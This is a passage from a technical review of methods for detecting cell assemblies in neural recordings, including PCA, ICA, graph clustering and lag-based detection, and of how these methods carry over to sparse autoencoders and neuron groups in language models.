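If there is only one assembly, its members are the cells with large weights in the eigenvector. PCA alone can't separate two assemblies of equal strength. Suppose a second group of five cells also has pairwise correlations of 0.1. Let u be the vector with equal weights on the first group and v the vector with equal weights on the second. Both have an eigenvalue of 1.4, and so does every combination of them, including (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Because all these directions have the same variance, sampling noise determines which two PCA returns, and each will usually include all ten cells. PCA can separate assemblies of different strengths only if their eigenvalues differ by clearly more than the sampling error, which is about 0.02 here.

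When assemblies share cells, principal component analysis mixes them, and more data can't fix this. Eigenvectors of a correlation matrix are at right angles to each other, but the weight vectors of overlapping assemblies are not. If two equally strong assemblies of five cells share two cells, one component is the sum of the assemblies, with its largest weights on the shared cells, and the other is their difference, with zero weight on the shared cells. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues saw this kind of mixing in a sleeping rat. They detected four assemblies, but the first principal component followed a mixture of two of them and the second a mixture of the other two.

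To solve this, they clustered the cells by their weights on the significant components, then averaged the cells that belonged to only one assembly. This requires every assembly to have at least one cell that belongs to no other assembly. Later work mostly uses ICA instead.

### How ICA separates them

ICA assumes that the recorded activity is a mixture of independent signals and finds the directions in which the distribution of activity is least like a bell curve. Mixing independent signals brings their distribution closer to a bell curve, so the least bell-shaped directions should correspond to the original signals. ICA suits cell assemblies because they are silent most of the time and briefly very active, so the distribution of their activity is far from a bell curve.

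The effect is easy to see with excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which is zero for a bell curve. A signal that is on in 0.5% of bins and otherwise off has an excess kurtosis of about 195. If two such signals are independent and have equal variance, the direction at angle θ between them has

variance = 1

excess kurtosis = 195(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The variance is the same at every angle, so PCA cannot distinguish the signal directions from any others. The kurtosis is 195 in the direction of either signal and 98 halfway between them. Gaussian background noise lowers both values, but the kurtosis still peaks in the same directions.

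Most researchers use an algorithm called FastICA. It takes only the significant principal components and rescales each to a variance of 1, a step called whitening. It then starts from a random direction w and repeats the update

w ← mean(z · g(w·z)) − mean(g′(w·z)) · w

where z is the whitened activity in one bin, the means run over all bins, and g is usually the hyperbolic tangent. After each update it resets w to length one, and it stops when w no longer changes. This choice of g corresponds to a measure that extreme values affect less than kurtosis. Because of the whitening, the final weight vectors need not be at right angles in the original data, so two assemblies can share cells.

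ICA fails if the assemblies' activity is Gaussian, because the data then has the same distribution in every direction. It can also fail if two assemblies usually fire together, since they are then not independent. ICA returns exactly as many components as PCA keeps, so if that number is wrong, the number of assemblies will be wrong too.

### Membership and strength over time

The weights are graded, so researchers need a threshold to list an assembly's members. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) includes a cell if the absolute value of its weight is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that assembly. In the example of five cells among 100, each member has a weight of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.22.

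Under this rule, an assembly is left with no members if it contains a fifth or more of all the cells with equal weights, because none of them passes the threshold. If a component is pure noise, four or five cells out of 100 still pass. Mölter and colleagues found spurious components when they relied on the Marchenko–Pastur bound, so they discarded any component whose weights a statistical test could not distinguish from a normal distribution.

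The strength of an assembly in bin t is

S(t) = (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ wᵢ²zᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of cell i and zᵢ its rescaled activity in that bin. The second term subtracts what each cell contributes alone. If all five cells in the example are three standard deviations above their averages, the first term is 45 and S is 36. If one cell is 15 standard deviations above its average and the others are at theirs, the first term is again 45 but S is 0.

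The method is still in use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, applied it with 20-millisecond bins to rats that had to learn new food locations every day. They counted an assembly as active when S peaked above 5. An assembly can pass this threshold without every member firing. In the example, S reaches 10.8 when three of the five cells are three standard deviations above their means.

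Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues applied the 2011 version of the method to 56 cells from the hippocampus and somatosensory cortex of a rat exploring a new object. They found three assemblies in about two minutes of data, two of which included cells from both regions. They warn against comparing an assembly's strength in the data used to find it with its strength in other data, because the selection alone inflates its apparent strength in the data used to find it.

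### When activity is correlated in time

The Marchenko–Pastur bound assumes that every bin is an independent sample. This is a poor assumption for calcium imaging, which records a fluorescent signal that fades slowly after each burst of spikes. Suppose each cell's signal changes only every tenth bin. The 10,000 bins then contain only 1,000 independent samples, and 100 independent cells can produce eigenvalues of up to about 1.73. With the usual bound of 1.21, many of these eigenvalues would count as assemblies.

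Circular shifts give a better null model. The researcher shifts each cell's recording by a different random amount and moves whatever runs off the end back to the start. This preserves each cell's firing rate and slow fluctuations but destroys the timing between cells. Mölter and colleagues repeat this 500 times and keep eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of the resulting distribution. The percentile should be taken over the largest eigenvalue from each repetition, because if it were taken over all the eigenvalues together, about five in 100 would pass by chance. In their simulated recordings, one of the methods found too many assemblies with the Marchenko–Pastur bound, and circular shifts largely corrected this.

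Circular shifts also destroy fluctuations that all the cells share, such as the rhythms of sleep. Cells that are merely active in a common state, such as the same phase of sleep, can therefore pass as an assembly when tested only against circular shifts. The control used by Pompili and colleagues reassigns spikes among neurons, which preserves the shared rhythm.

### Grouping moments instead of cells

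Similarity graph clustering uses the graph methods of the previous section, but its nodes are moments in time. In the version that Mölter and colleagues tested, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Mark each cell as active when its signal is more than two standard deviations above its mean.
2. Keep only the moments with more active cells than shuffled data would produce.
3. Link each moment to the few others with the most similar sets of active cells, about six if there are 400 moments.
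4. Estimate the number of communities by fitting a statistical model of the graph, and find them with spectral clustering.
5. Average the moments in each community, and assign a cell to the assembly if it is active in at least a fifth of them.

Each moment belongs to one group, but a cell can be active in the moments of several groups. This solves the problem with unit S in the previous section, which worked with two groups but could belong to only one. However, the method assumes that only one assembly is active at a time. This was nearly true in the simulations, where each assembly became active about once every 100 seconds. It is probably false for almost every token in a language model, since a single word can require processing grammar, topic and tone at once.

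The algorithm was roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than the others in the comparison, but its running time did not grow with the number of cells.

### Frequent item sets

Frequent item set mining comes from the analysis of shopping baskets. Each time bin is a basket, the active cells are the items in it, and the algorithm looks for sets of cells that are often active together. The search is feasible because a set can't appear more often than any of its subsets. If cells A and B are rarely active together, the algorithm can skip every larger set that contains both.

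With so many possible sets, some will be active together repeatedly by chance. Suppose 100 independent cells are each active in 5% of 10,000 bins. Of the about 160,000 possible groups of three, roughly 300 will be active together at least six times, but almost certainly none of the 75 million possible groups of five will. The version that Mölter and colleagues tested therefore classifies each set by its size and the number of times its cells are active together, and discards sets whose combination of size and count also occurs in 1,000 shuffled datasets. It then compares sets that contain one another and keeps the more convincing one.

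Item set mining can detect structure that pairwise scores miss. In the earlier example, three units are active two at a time but never all together. A co-activation graph connects them in a triangle, as it would if all three were active together, whereas item set mining would find the three pairs and no triple.

Its weakness is that every member has to be active each time. If each cell takes part in 80% of its assembly's activations, all five members of a small assembly will appear together in a third of activations, but all 20 members of a large one will do so in only 1%. The method then splits the large assembly into many small pieces.

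### Assemblies with time lags

The methods described so far would miss a group that always fires in the same order with gaps longer than a bin. Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, look for such groups by counting how often cell B fires k bins after cell A, for each lag k up to a chosen maximum.

Shared changes in firing rate would raise this count even if the cells were not linked. Russo and Durstewitz correct for this by subtracting the count for the opposite lag. Suppose B follows A by three bins 180 times, and A follows B by three bins 120 times. A shared change in rate should affect both counts about equally, so only the difference, 60, is evidence of a link. The correction also removes real links that are equally strong at the same lag in both directions.

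The algorithm then treats each significant pair as a single unit and tests it against the remaining cells, so groups can grow step by step. It repeats the search for different bin widths and can give each group the width with the strongest evidence. In simulations, it found five kinds of assembly at once, from exact synchrony to slow joint rises in firing, and wrongly assigned about 0.5% of cells.

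In rats, the best bin width depended on the brain area. It was mostly 15 to 50 milliseconds for assemblies in the entorhinal cortex and 120 to 700 milliseconds for those in the anterior cingulate cortex. In the hippocampus, widths above 100 milliseconds appeared only during a task that required the rat to alternate between two choices, not while it explored freely. A single bin width would have missed many of these assemblies.

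Londei, Arena and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method on mouse recordings from the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, and 24 other areas (*Connecting the dots in the zona incerta*). About 29% of zona incerta cells formed assemblies with at least half of the other areas recorded in the same session. When they circularly shifted the data as a check, only about 15 in a million pairs passed as assemblies. This suggests that few of the detected assemblies arose by chance, but the shifts also break up shared changes in firing rate, so the check doesn't show how well the method corrects for those. A lag between two areas also doesn't prove that one drives the other, because a third area could send input to both with different delays.

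Billeh and colleagues record the order of firing in a directed graph. Whenever cell B fires, their measure adds a contribution that depends on how long ago cell A last fired:

contribution = exp(−time since A's last spike / τ)

For real recordings, the method sets τ to 5 milliseconds to imitate the brief effect of one cell on another. It then subtracts the signal's average, rescales the signal and sets negative results to zero. If cells A and B both fire regularly ten times a second and B always fires 2 milliseconds after A, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.65 and the link from B to A has a strength of zero. For cells that inhibit others, the method uses a different curve, which rises with time since the last spike.

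The random-walk method described in the previous section then looks for communities at all scales. It identified four groups of 50 simulated cells that fired one after another. In a simulated network with ten clusters of excitatory cells, it placed 99.5% of cells correctly. Modularity maximisation placed 49 to 68% correctly on the same graph, and hierarchical clustering at most 22%. But the method assigns each cell to only one group at any given scale, whereas PCA-ICA allows groups to overlap.

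### What carries over to artificial networks

The calculations work on any activation matrix, and language models have the advantage that researchers can run them on as many tokens as their computing resources allow. For the roughly 530,000 feed-forward neurons of Qwen2.5-7B (n) and ten million tokens (B), √(n/B) is 0.23. A group of six neurons would then need pairwise correlations above about 0.05 to stand out. But the correlation matrix would be enormous, so researchers often analyse one layer at a time and can't find groups that span layers.

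The Marchenko–Pastur bound is as unreliable for text as for calcium imaging, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and a style. Circular shifts preserve the slow fluctuations of each unit, but they also break the alignment between units that respond to the same kind of document, so such units would count as an ensemble. If the aim is to find ensembles within computer code, the shuffling should stay within code.

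Fixed lags are less useful in text than in brains. They work for set phrases, but a closing bracket may come three or three hundred tokens after the opening one.

Many artificial neurons also have graded activations that can fall well below their average, whereas the spike count of a cell that rarely fires can't fall far below its average. The strength S(t) is a square, so it is just as high when all the members are far below average as when they are equally far above. In a language model, an ensemble could therefore look active when its units are jointly suppressed.

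A few components can also dominate the variance and hide weaker ensembles. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for 100 units add up to 100, so if one fluctuation shared by all the units has an eigenvalue of 50, the others average about 0.5. An ensemble that would otherwise have an eigenvalue of 1.4 then has one of about 0.7. This is above the remaining noise, which reaches about 0.6, but below the bound of 1.21. The dominant component has to be removed and the data rescaled before the bound is useful again.

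Extreme values also cause problems for ICA. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, point out that some dimensions of a language model's activation vectors are systematically larger than the rest and that a few tokens produce massive activations. A signal that appears on only one token in a million has an excess kurtosis of about a million, so a search for heavy tails may find that token instead of an ensemble. Liu and Han divide each token's activation vector by its length before running ICA. On a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, FastICA fully converged on eight of the 12 layers with this step and two without it. On 100,000 tokens, it fully converged on seven layers in both cases.

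### Masking groups of neurons found with ICA

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis (ICA) from brain imaging, where researchers use it to find regions that are active together. They applied FastICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, and called the neurons with the largest weights in each component a functional network. They then masked ten of these networks at once (less than 2% of the neurons in GPT-2) and compared this with masking a random 15%.

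| GPT-2, fine-tuned for each task | Normal | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
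| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD, F1 score) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The networks clearly contain neurons that GPT-2 depends on, but it is less clear that these neurons matter as groups. On AG News, masking one network at a time had very uneven effects. Masking one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57.5%, almost as low as masking all ten together. Masking any of three others reduced it to between 66 and 70%. Masking any of the remaining six, including the largest, with 72 neurons, left it at 84% or higher.

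The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 neurons, but together the networks cover less than 2% of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons, or at most 184, so they must overlap heavily. A few very important neurons that appear in several networks could account for most of the damage. Masking only those neurons, and then only the rest of each network, would show whether they do.

The choice of neurons makes this explanation more plausible. Liu and colleagues recorded the outputs of each feed-forward block, 768 per layer in GPT-2, instead of the hidden neurons inside it. These outputs feed directly into the vector that the model passes from layer to layer, where some dimensions are much larger than others. The procedure as described doesn't rescale each neuron first, so neurons with large fluctuations tend to get large weights. Random neurons are therefore a weak comparison, and a fairer one would use neurons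 with equally large activity that ICA had not grouped.

Masking ten networks reduced the two larger models' scores to zero or nearly zero. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 84.4% to 0% on film reviews and from 71.9% to 0% on news topics, and ChatGLM3-6B fell from 91.3% to 0.3% on news topics. Guessing would give about 50% on film reviews, so a score of zero means the model no longer produced usable answers. Liu and colleagues say that the models could no longer write coherent text. These results are evidence of general damage and don't link any network to a particular function.

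In the reverse experiment, they kept the neurons in the networks and masked all the others. GPT-2 reached 68.5% on AG News with only 86 neurons and its normal 86.1% with 1,606, or 17% of the total. They left the attention layers intact, which may explain why so few neurons were enough.

Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts and looked for similar ones in 100 other texts, one text at a time. They counted two networks as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons. In GPT-2 they found hundreds of matches for most templates, but in ChatGLM3-6B they found only 19 in total for all ten templates across four kinds of text. They suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks than ten components can capture, but the result is equally compatible with the networks being unstable.

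In the follow-up *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) did rescale each neuron and used the hidden neurons instead of the outputs. They also switched to spatial ICA, which looks for patterns of weights that are independent across neurons instead of signals that are independent over time. To make the computation manageable, they ran it on one layer and 40 texts at a time, extracting 128 networks per run. They kept the neurons that appeared in any of the networks and removed 20% of the model.

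The results were slightly better than those of the best existing method. The perplexity of Vicuna-7B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 11.3 to 16.4, compared with 16.7 for the existing method without its correction term. But combining thousands of networks into one list discards the grouping, so the experiment tests whether ICA can pick out important neurons, but not whether the neurons in one network belong together.

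*FNF* (2026) applies spatial ICA to the outputs of whole transformer blocks and reports that each family of language models has functional networks distinctive enough to serve as a fingerprint. Such consistency would be unlikely if the networks were only noise, but it could come from each family's unusually large dimensions, which are also a lasting property of a model.

Liu and Han instead apply ICA to the vector that passes from layer to layer and interpret each component as a direction, without turning its weights into a list of members. Expert annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and labeled 127 of them with high confidence. They tested labels with new sentences. One GPT-2 component responded strongly to "after" in "after I finished my homework" (a score of −22.4), but hardly at all to "when" in its place (−1.0).

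Earlier studies had found that ICA components were no easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han blame this partly on standard software that often failed to converge on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) objects more fundamentally that a model's features may not be statistically independent, and that classical ICA can't find more components than the data have dimensions. The limit in GPT-2 Small is 768 components per layer, but superposition may allow a layer to represent many more features.

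## Dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders

Unlike ICA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more groups than there are units. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually holds several times as many directions as the layer has units. If the units are neurons, each direction is a weighted group of neurons, and a neuron can belong to any number of groups. But the groups depend on the training objective, which can favor the wrong ones when features often occur together.

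### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activations of one layer on one token, with one entry per neuron. The encoder turns x into a longer vector f, with one entry per dictionary feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector b_pre centres the data, and b_enc, which is usually negative, keeps a feature silent unless the evidence for it is strong enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

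x̂ = b_pre + Σ_k f_k d_k

Here d_k is the direction of feature k, which forms one column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the total activity of the features. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could reconstruct the data perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Researchers usually fix the length of each d_k at one, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking f and lengthening the directions.

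The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the autoencoder underestimates how strong features are. If a single feature has true strength a and the autoencoder estimates it as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is estimated as 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 is estimated as 0.

Two other designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, but it's the same for every token, however simple or complex. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Suppose the encoder produces 3.0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on one token and 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on another. TopK with K = 2 keeps two features on each token, while JumpReLU with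 every threshold set to 0.5 keeps two on the first and none on the second.

JumpReLU is harder to train because its penalty usually counts the active features, and a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes that count. The ordinary gradient therefore carries no information about where the threshold should be. Training uses an approximate gradient instead, which adds a setting to tune.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control sparsity by choosing how often a feature should be active and adjusting its bias during training until the feature meets that target. In the version they tested on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, groups of features have different targets, so one dictionary can hold both common and rare features.

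### Features as overlapping ensembles

When an SAE learns from neuron activations, the entries of d_k show which neurons take part in feature k. A large positive entry means that the neuron's activation is higher when the feature is active, and a negative entry means that it is lower. In the earlier five-unit example, S works with A and B on one function and with C and D on another. A graph partition has to put S in only one group, but a dictionary can hold two features, one with equal weights on A, B and S and the other with equal weights on C, D and S.

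ICA could also separate these two. ICA Lens (*Future projects*) describes a partial way around its limit on the number of components, which is to run ICA on several datasets and compare the resulting directions.

The decoder also explains what pairwise scores measure. If the features vary independently and the dictionary rebuilds the data exactly, the covariance of neurons i and j is

cov(x_i, x_j) = Σ_k var(f_k) d_ki d_kj

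where d_ki is the weight of neuron i in feature k. The co-activation of two neurons is therefore a sum over all the features they share, and the terms can cancel. Suppose two neurons share one feature with weights of the same sign and another with weights of opposite signs. If all the weights are equal in size and the two features vary equally, the covariance is zero. A co-activation graph would show no link between them, although they take part in the same two functions.

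Turning a feature into a list of member neurons requires a cutoff, as with ICA. The sparsity in an SAE limits the number of active features per token, not the number of neurons per feature, so a decoder column can have small weights on thousands of neurons. The encoder's weights may differ from the decoder's. For example, the encoder may give weight to a neuron only because that neuron helps distinguish the feature from a similar one.

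Many SAEs are trained instead on the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer and to which each layer adds its output. Its coordinates are not natural units, because one could rotate them all and adjust the weight matrices to compensate without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer would change the result, because the layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. The layer's outputs have no such function acting on each coordinate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that explaining a behaviour took about 100 times as many of these output coordinates as hidden neurons.

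The decoder weights of a residual-stream feature describe a direction, and the direction's largest coordinates do not form a useful ensemble. Such a feature is also hard to trace back to neurons. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons but adds a vector of only 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, so many combinations of neurons produce the same direction.

### Three features in two neurons

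The smallest case of superposition has three features and two neurons. Suppose the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each token contains exactly one feature, with strength 1, and the three features are equally common. Both neurons have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and their correlation is zero, so a co-activation graph has two nodes and no link. The only possible groupings are one group of two neurons or two groups of one, and neither corresponds to three features. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred direction, and ICA returns at most two components.

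A dictionary with three elements recovers the features exactly. Its encoder and decoder both use the three directions as weights, with no biases. On a token with feature A, the encoder computes 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activations exactly from the resulting code, (1, 0, 0).

The L1 penalty also favours this dictionary over one with a positive and a negative direction for each neuron. The neuron dictionary could rebuild every token too, but B and C would each need two active elements with a total strength of 1.37. Its average total strength would be 1.24, compared with 1 for the true features. B and C involve the same two neurons with weights of the same size, so the signs of the weights are needed to tell them apart.

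The recovery depends on sparsity. If A and B are active together, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the right pair at half strength. If B is less than half as strong as A, the encoder gives zero for B. If all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the neurons' activations are the same as when no feature is active.

The layer width needed to represent features depends on the method used to recover them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost quadratically with the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. An SAE's encoder applies one linear map and then a cutoff, so it may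 miss features that a slower search would find.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

An SAE can find a feature because neurons co-activate. But co-activation between features causes errors, because the SAE can often reduce its total activity by representing two features as one.

Suppose a model has one feature for European cities and another for Paris. Their directions are at right angles, each has strength 1, and the Paris feature never appears without the city feature. A faithful dictionary represents Paris with two active features, for a total strength of 2. The SAE can reduce this total by pointing its Paris feature along the sum of both directions. That feature alone then reconstructs the same vector with strength 1.41, and the city feature is active only for other European cities.

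This is called absorption, and all three designs favor it because it lowers the L1 penalty, cuts the number of active features that JumpReLU penalizes from two to one, and frees a place for another feature in TopK. It also distorts any later co-activation analysis. If the city feature belongs on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and Paris on 200 of those, their phi coefficient should be 0.43. After absorption, the city feature no longer fires on the Paris tokens, and the coefficient falls to −0.04, so the two features look slightly opposed.

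Splitting can arise in the same way. Every mention of a day of the week names a particular day, so each of the seven specific features can absorb the general day-of-the-week feature. The general feature then never has to be active, and the dictionary needs seven elements instead of eight. If the original directions are at right angles and equally strong, any two of the seven new features have a cosine similarity of 0.5. One could therefore see that they are related from their decoder directions, but not from their activity, because two of them rarely apply to the same token.

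An SAE merges two features when they almost always occur together. Suppose two features of strength 1, at right angles, appear together on 90 tokens and alone on five tokens each. If the dictionary has room for only one more element, pointing it halfway between them leaves a total squared error of 5, while pointing it along either feature leaves an error of 95, so the SAE learns the mixture. If the two features never occur apart, a larger dictionary doesn't separate them, because the data contain only their sum.

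### When recovery is possible

Chen and colleagues give conditions under which the true features can be recovered. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and that every feature is reasonably strong when it appears. The feature directions must be nearly at right angles. The condition on co-occurrence is

ρ = max over i ≠ j of (tokens with both i and j active) / (tokens with i active)

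ρ ≪ 1/√n

where n is the number of features. In words, no feature may share more than a small fraction of its tokens with any other single feature. For 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. For a million, it is 0.1%.

If all these conditions hold, any other dictionary that meets them and reconstructs the data exactly must contain nearly the same directions, apart from differences in order, scale and splitting. Splitting remains possible because several fragments can always replace one feature. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds the features when the directions are random. The critical level is again 1/√n, and in their simulations recovery fell sharply as ρ approached it.

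Independent features easily satisfy this condition. If 10,000 independent features are each active on 0.1% of tokens, chance overlap gives a ρ of about 0.1%, with some sampling noise. But related concepts can far exceed the limit. In the earlier example, every Paris token is also a city token, so ρ is 1, which is 100 times the limit for 10,000 features. Such pairs are common in natural language, and a single one violates the condition.

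An SAE trained on a real model may still recover some features when the theorem's conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the three features at 120 degrees are far from orthogonal, but a dictionary recovers them because they never occur together. If only a few pairs of features violate the conditions, the damage may also be local. But the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery where features are strongly related, which is where one would most expect to find ensembles of features.

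### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

An SAE's decoder can spread a feature over thousands of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use a method that limits the number of neurons directly. They take the activation matrix A of one feed-forward layer, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it by a product:

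A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, with a positive or negative weight for each neuron. Each column of Y gives the nonnegative strengths of the features on one token. The algorithm alternates between updating Z and updating Y to reduce the error. It also keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero, so each feature is a list of neurons with signed weights.

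The method has no encoder and uses a small dictionary. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons. The method lets groups overlap, but at this size it can't find more features than neurons, as an SAE can. Systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale remain limited, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Shafran and colleagues amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and another language model judged whether the text expressed the feature's concept and remained fluent. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, their features did better than SAE features at every layer tested and often matched or beat directions derived from labelled examples. The comparison with SAEs is uneven, though, because the public SAEs had much larger dictionaries. Shafran and colleagues drew 100 features at random from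 these dictionaries, whereas a factorisation with only 100 features has to concentrate on common patterns that may be easier to steer. They also trained an SAE on the same data with the same number of features, but 100 is unusually few for an SAE.

A second experiment shows overlapping groups more clearly. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the logit of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered those of the other six by 0.4 to 2.0. The other days followed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions (Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6). A partition would have to put the core neurons with one day or in a separate group, and either choice would hide how the model combines them with each day's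 own neurons.

Factorising the features again with a smaller dictionary merged the individual days into broader groups, such as the weekend. Shafran and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting in SAEs may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than an artefact of training. The merging is weak evidence for this, because any data will produce broader groups if the dictionary shrinks. The intervention on the core neurons is stronger evidence, but it covers only one family of concepts.

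### Are neurons already good enough?

Dictionaries are most useful if individual neurons are poor units of analysis. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a consensus that they are, but several results from 2026 challenge that view.

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and using SAE features instead did not reduce the number needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of feed-forward layers instead of the hidden neurons, and partly because their attribution method was less accurate.

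They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. These groups are ensembles too, although they came from attribution and human judgement rather than co-activation. Arora and colleagues say that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to cluster them.

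In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition in image models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job. Cammarata says that much of what looks like a mixture of concepts is a neuron extending from one concept to related ones. For instance, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

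In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the circuits around them, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

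The sparsity result is compatible with superposition. Features can share neurons without much interference only if few are active at once, so a network in superposition should have sparse activity. The number of roles per neuron is more relevant evidence, but it depends on what counts as a role and how much weak activations count. A feature spread thinly over many neurons would appear mainly in the weak activations, and a 2.9% rise in loss shows that these still carry some information.

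The sparsity is also less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's method keeps rose from about 8% to 18%.

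A neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may be orthogonal without lining up with the neurons. The two features with equal and opposite weights in the covariance example are such a case. Both neurons respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons. Dictionary learning would still help in this case, and ICA might be enough.

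Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the residual stream needs compression because it has to carry information from every layer in relatively few dimensions, while superposition among the MLP neurons would add too much interference. If this is right, SAEs are more useful for the residual stream, where the coordinates are not natural units, and neurons may be adequate units for finding ensembles inside MLP layers.

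A neuron with one clear function can still have misleading co-activation statistics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning, but it will be active with neurons for computer security on some tokens and with neurons for the Bible on others. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact. Clear individual neurons would make such groups easier to interpret, but researchers would still have to find the groups.

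## Grouping dictionary features that fire together

Dictionary features are easier to interpret than neurons, but there are far more of them. The public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) points out that a single sentence can activate thousands of features. Many of these respond to punctuation or formatting, and a single idea may be spread over several features. Researchers have therefore started to group features, using the same kinds of co-activation statistics as for neurons.

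Putting each unit in only one group does less harm with features than with neurons, because a feature is more likely to have a single meaning. But any errors in the autoencoder carry over to the groups. For example, absorption can stop the feature for European cities from firing on "Paris", which hides its link to the feature for Paris. Counting co-activations over a wider window of text partly fixes this, since texts that mention Paris often mention other European cities.

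### Feature lobes

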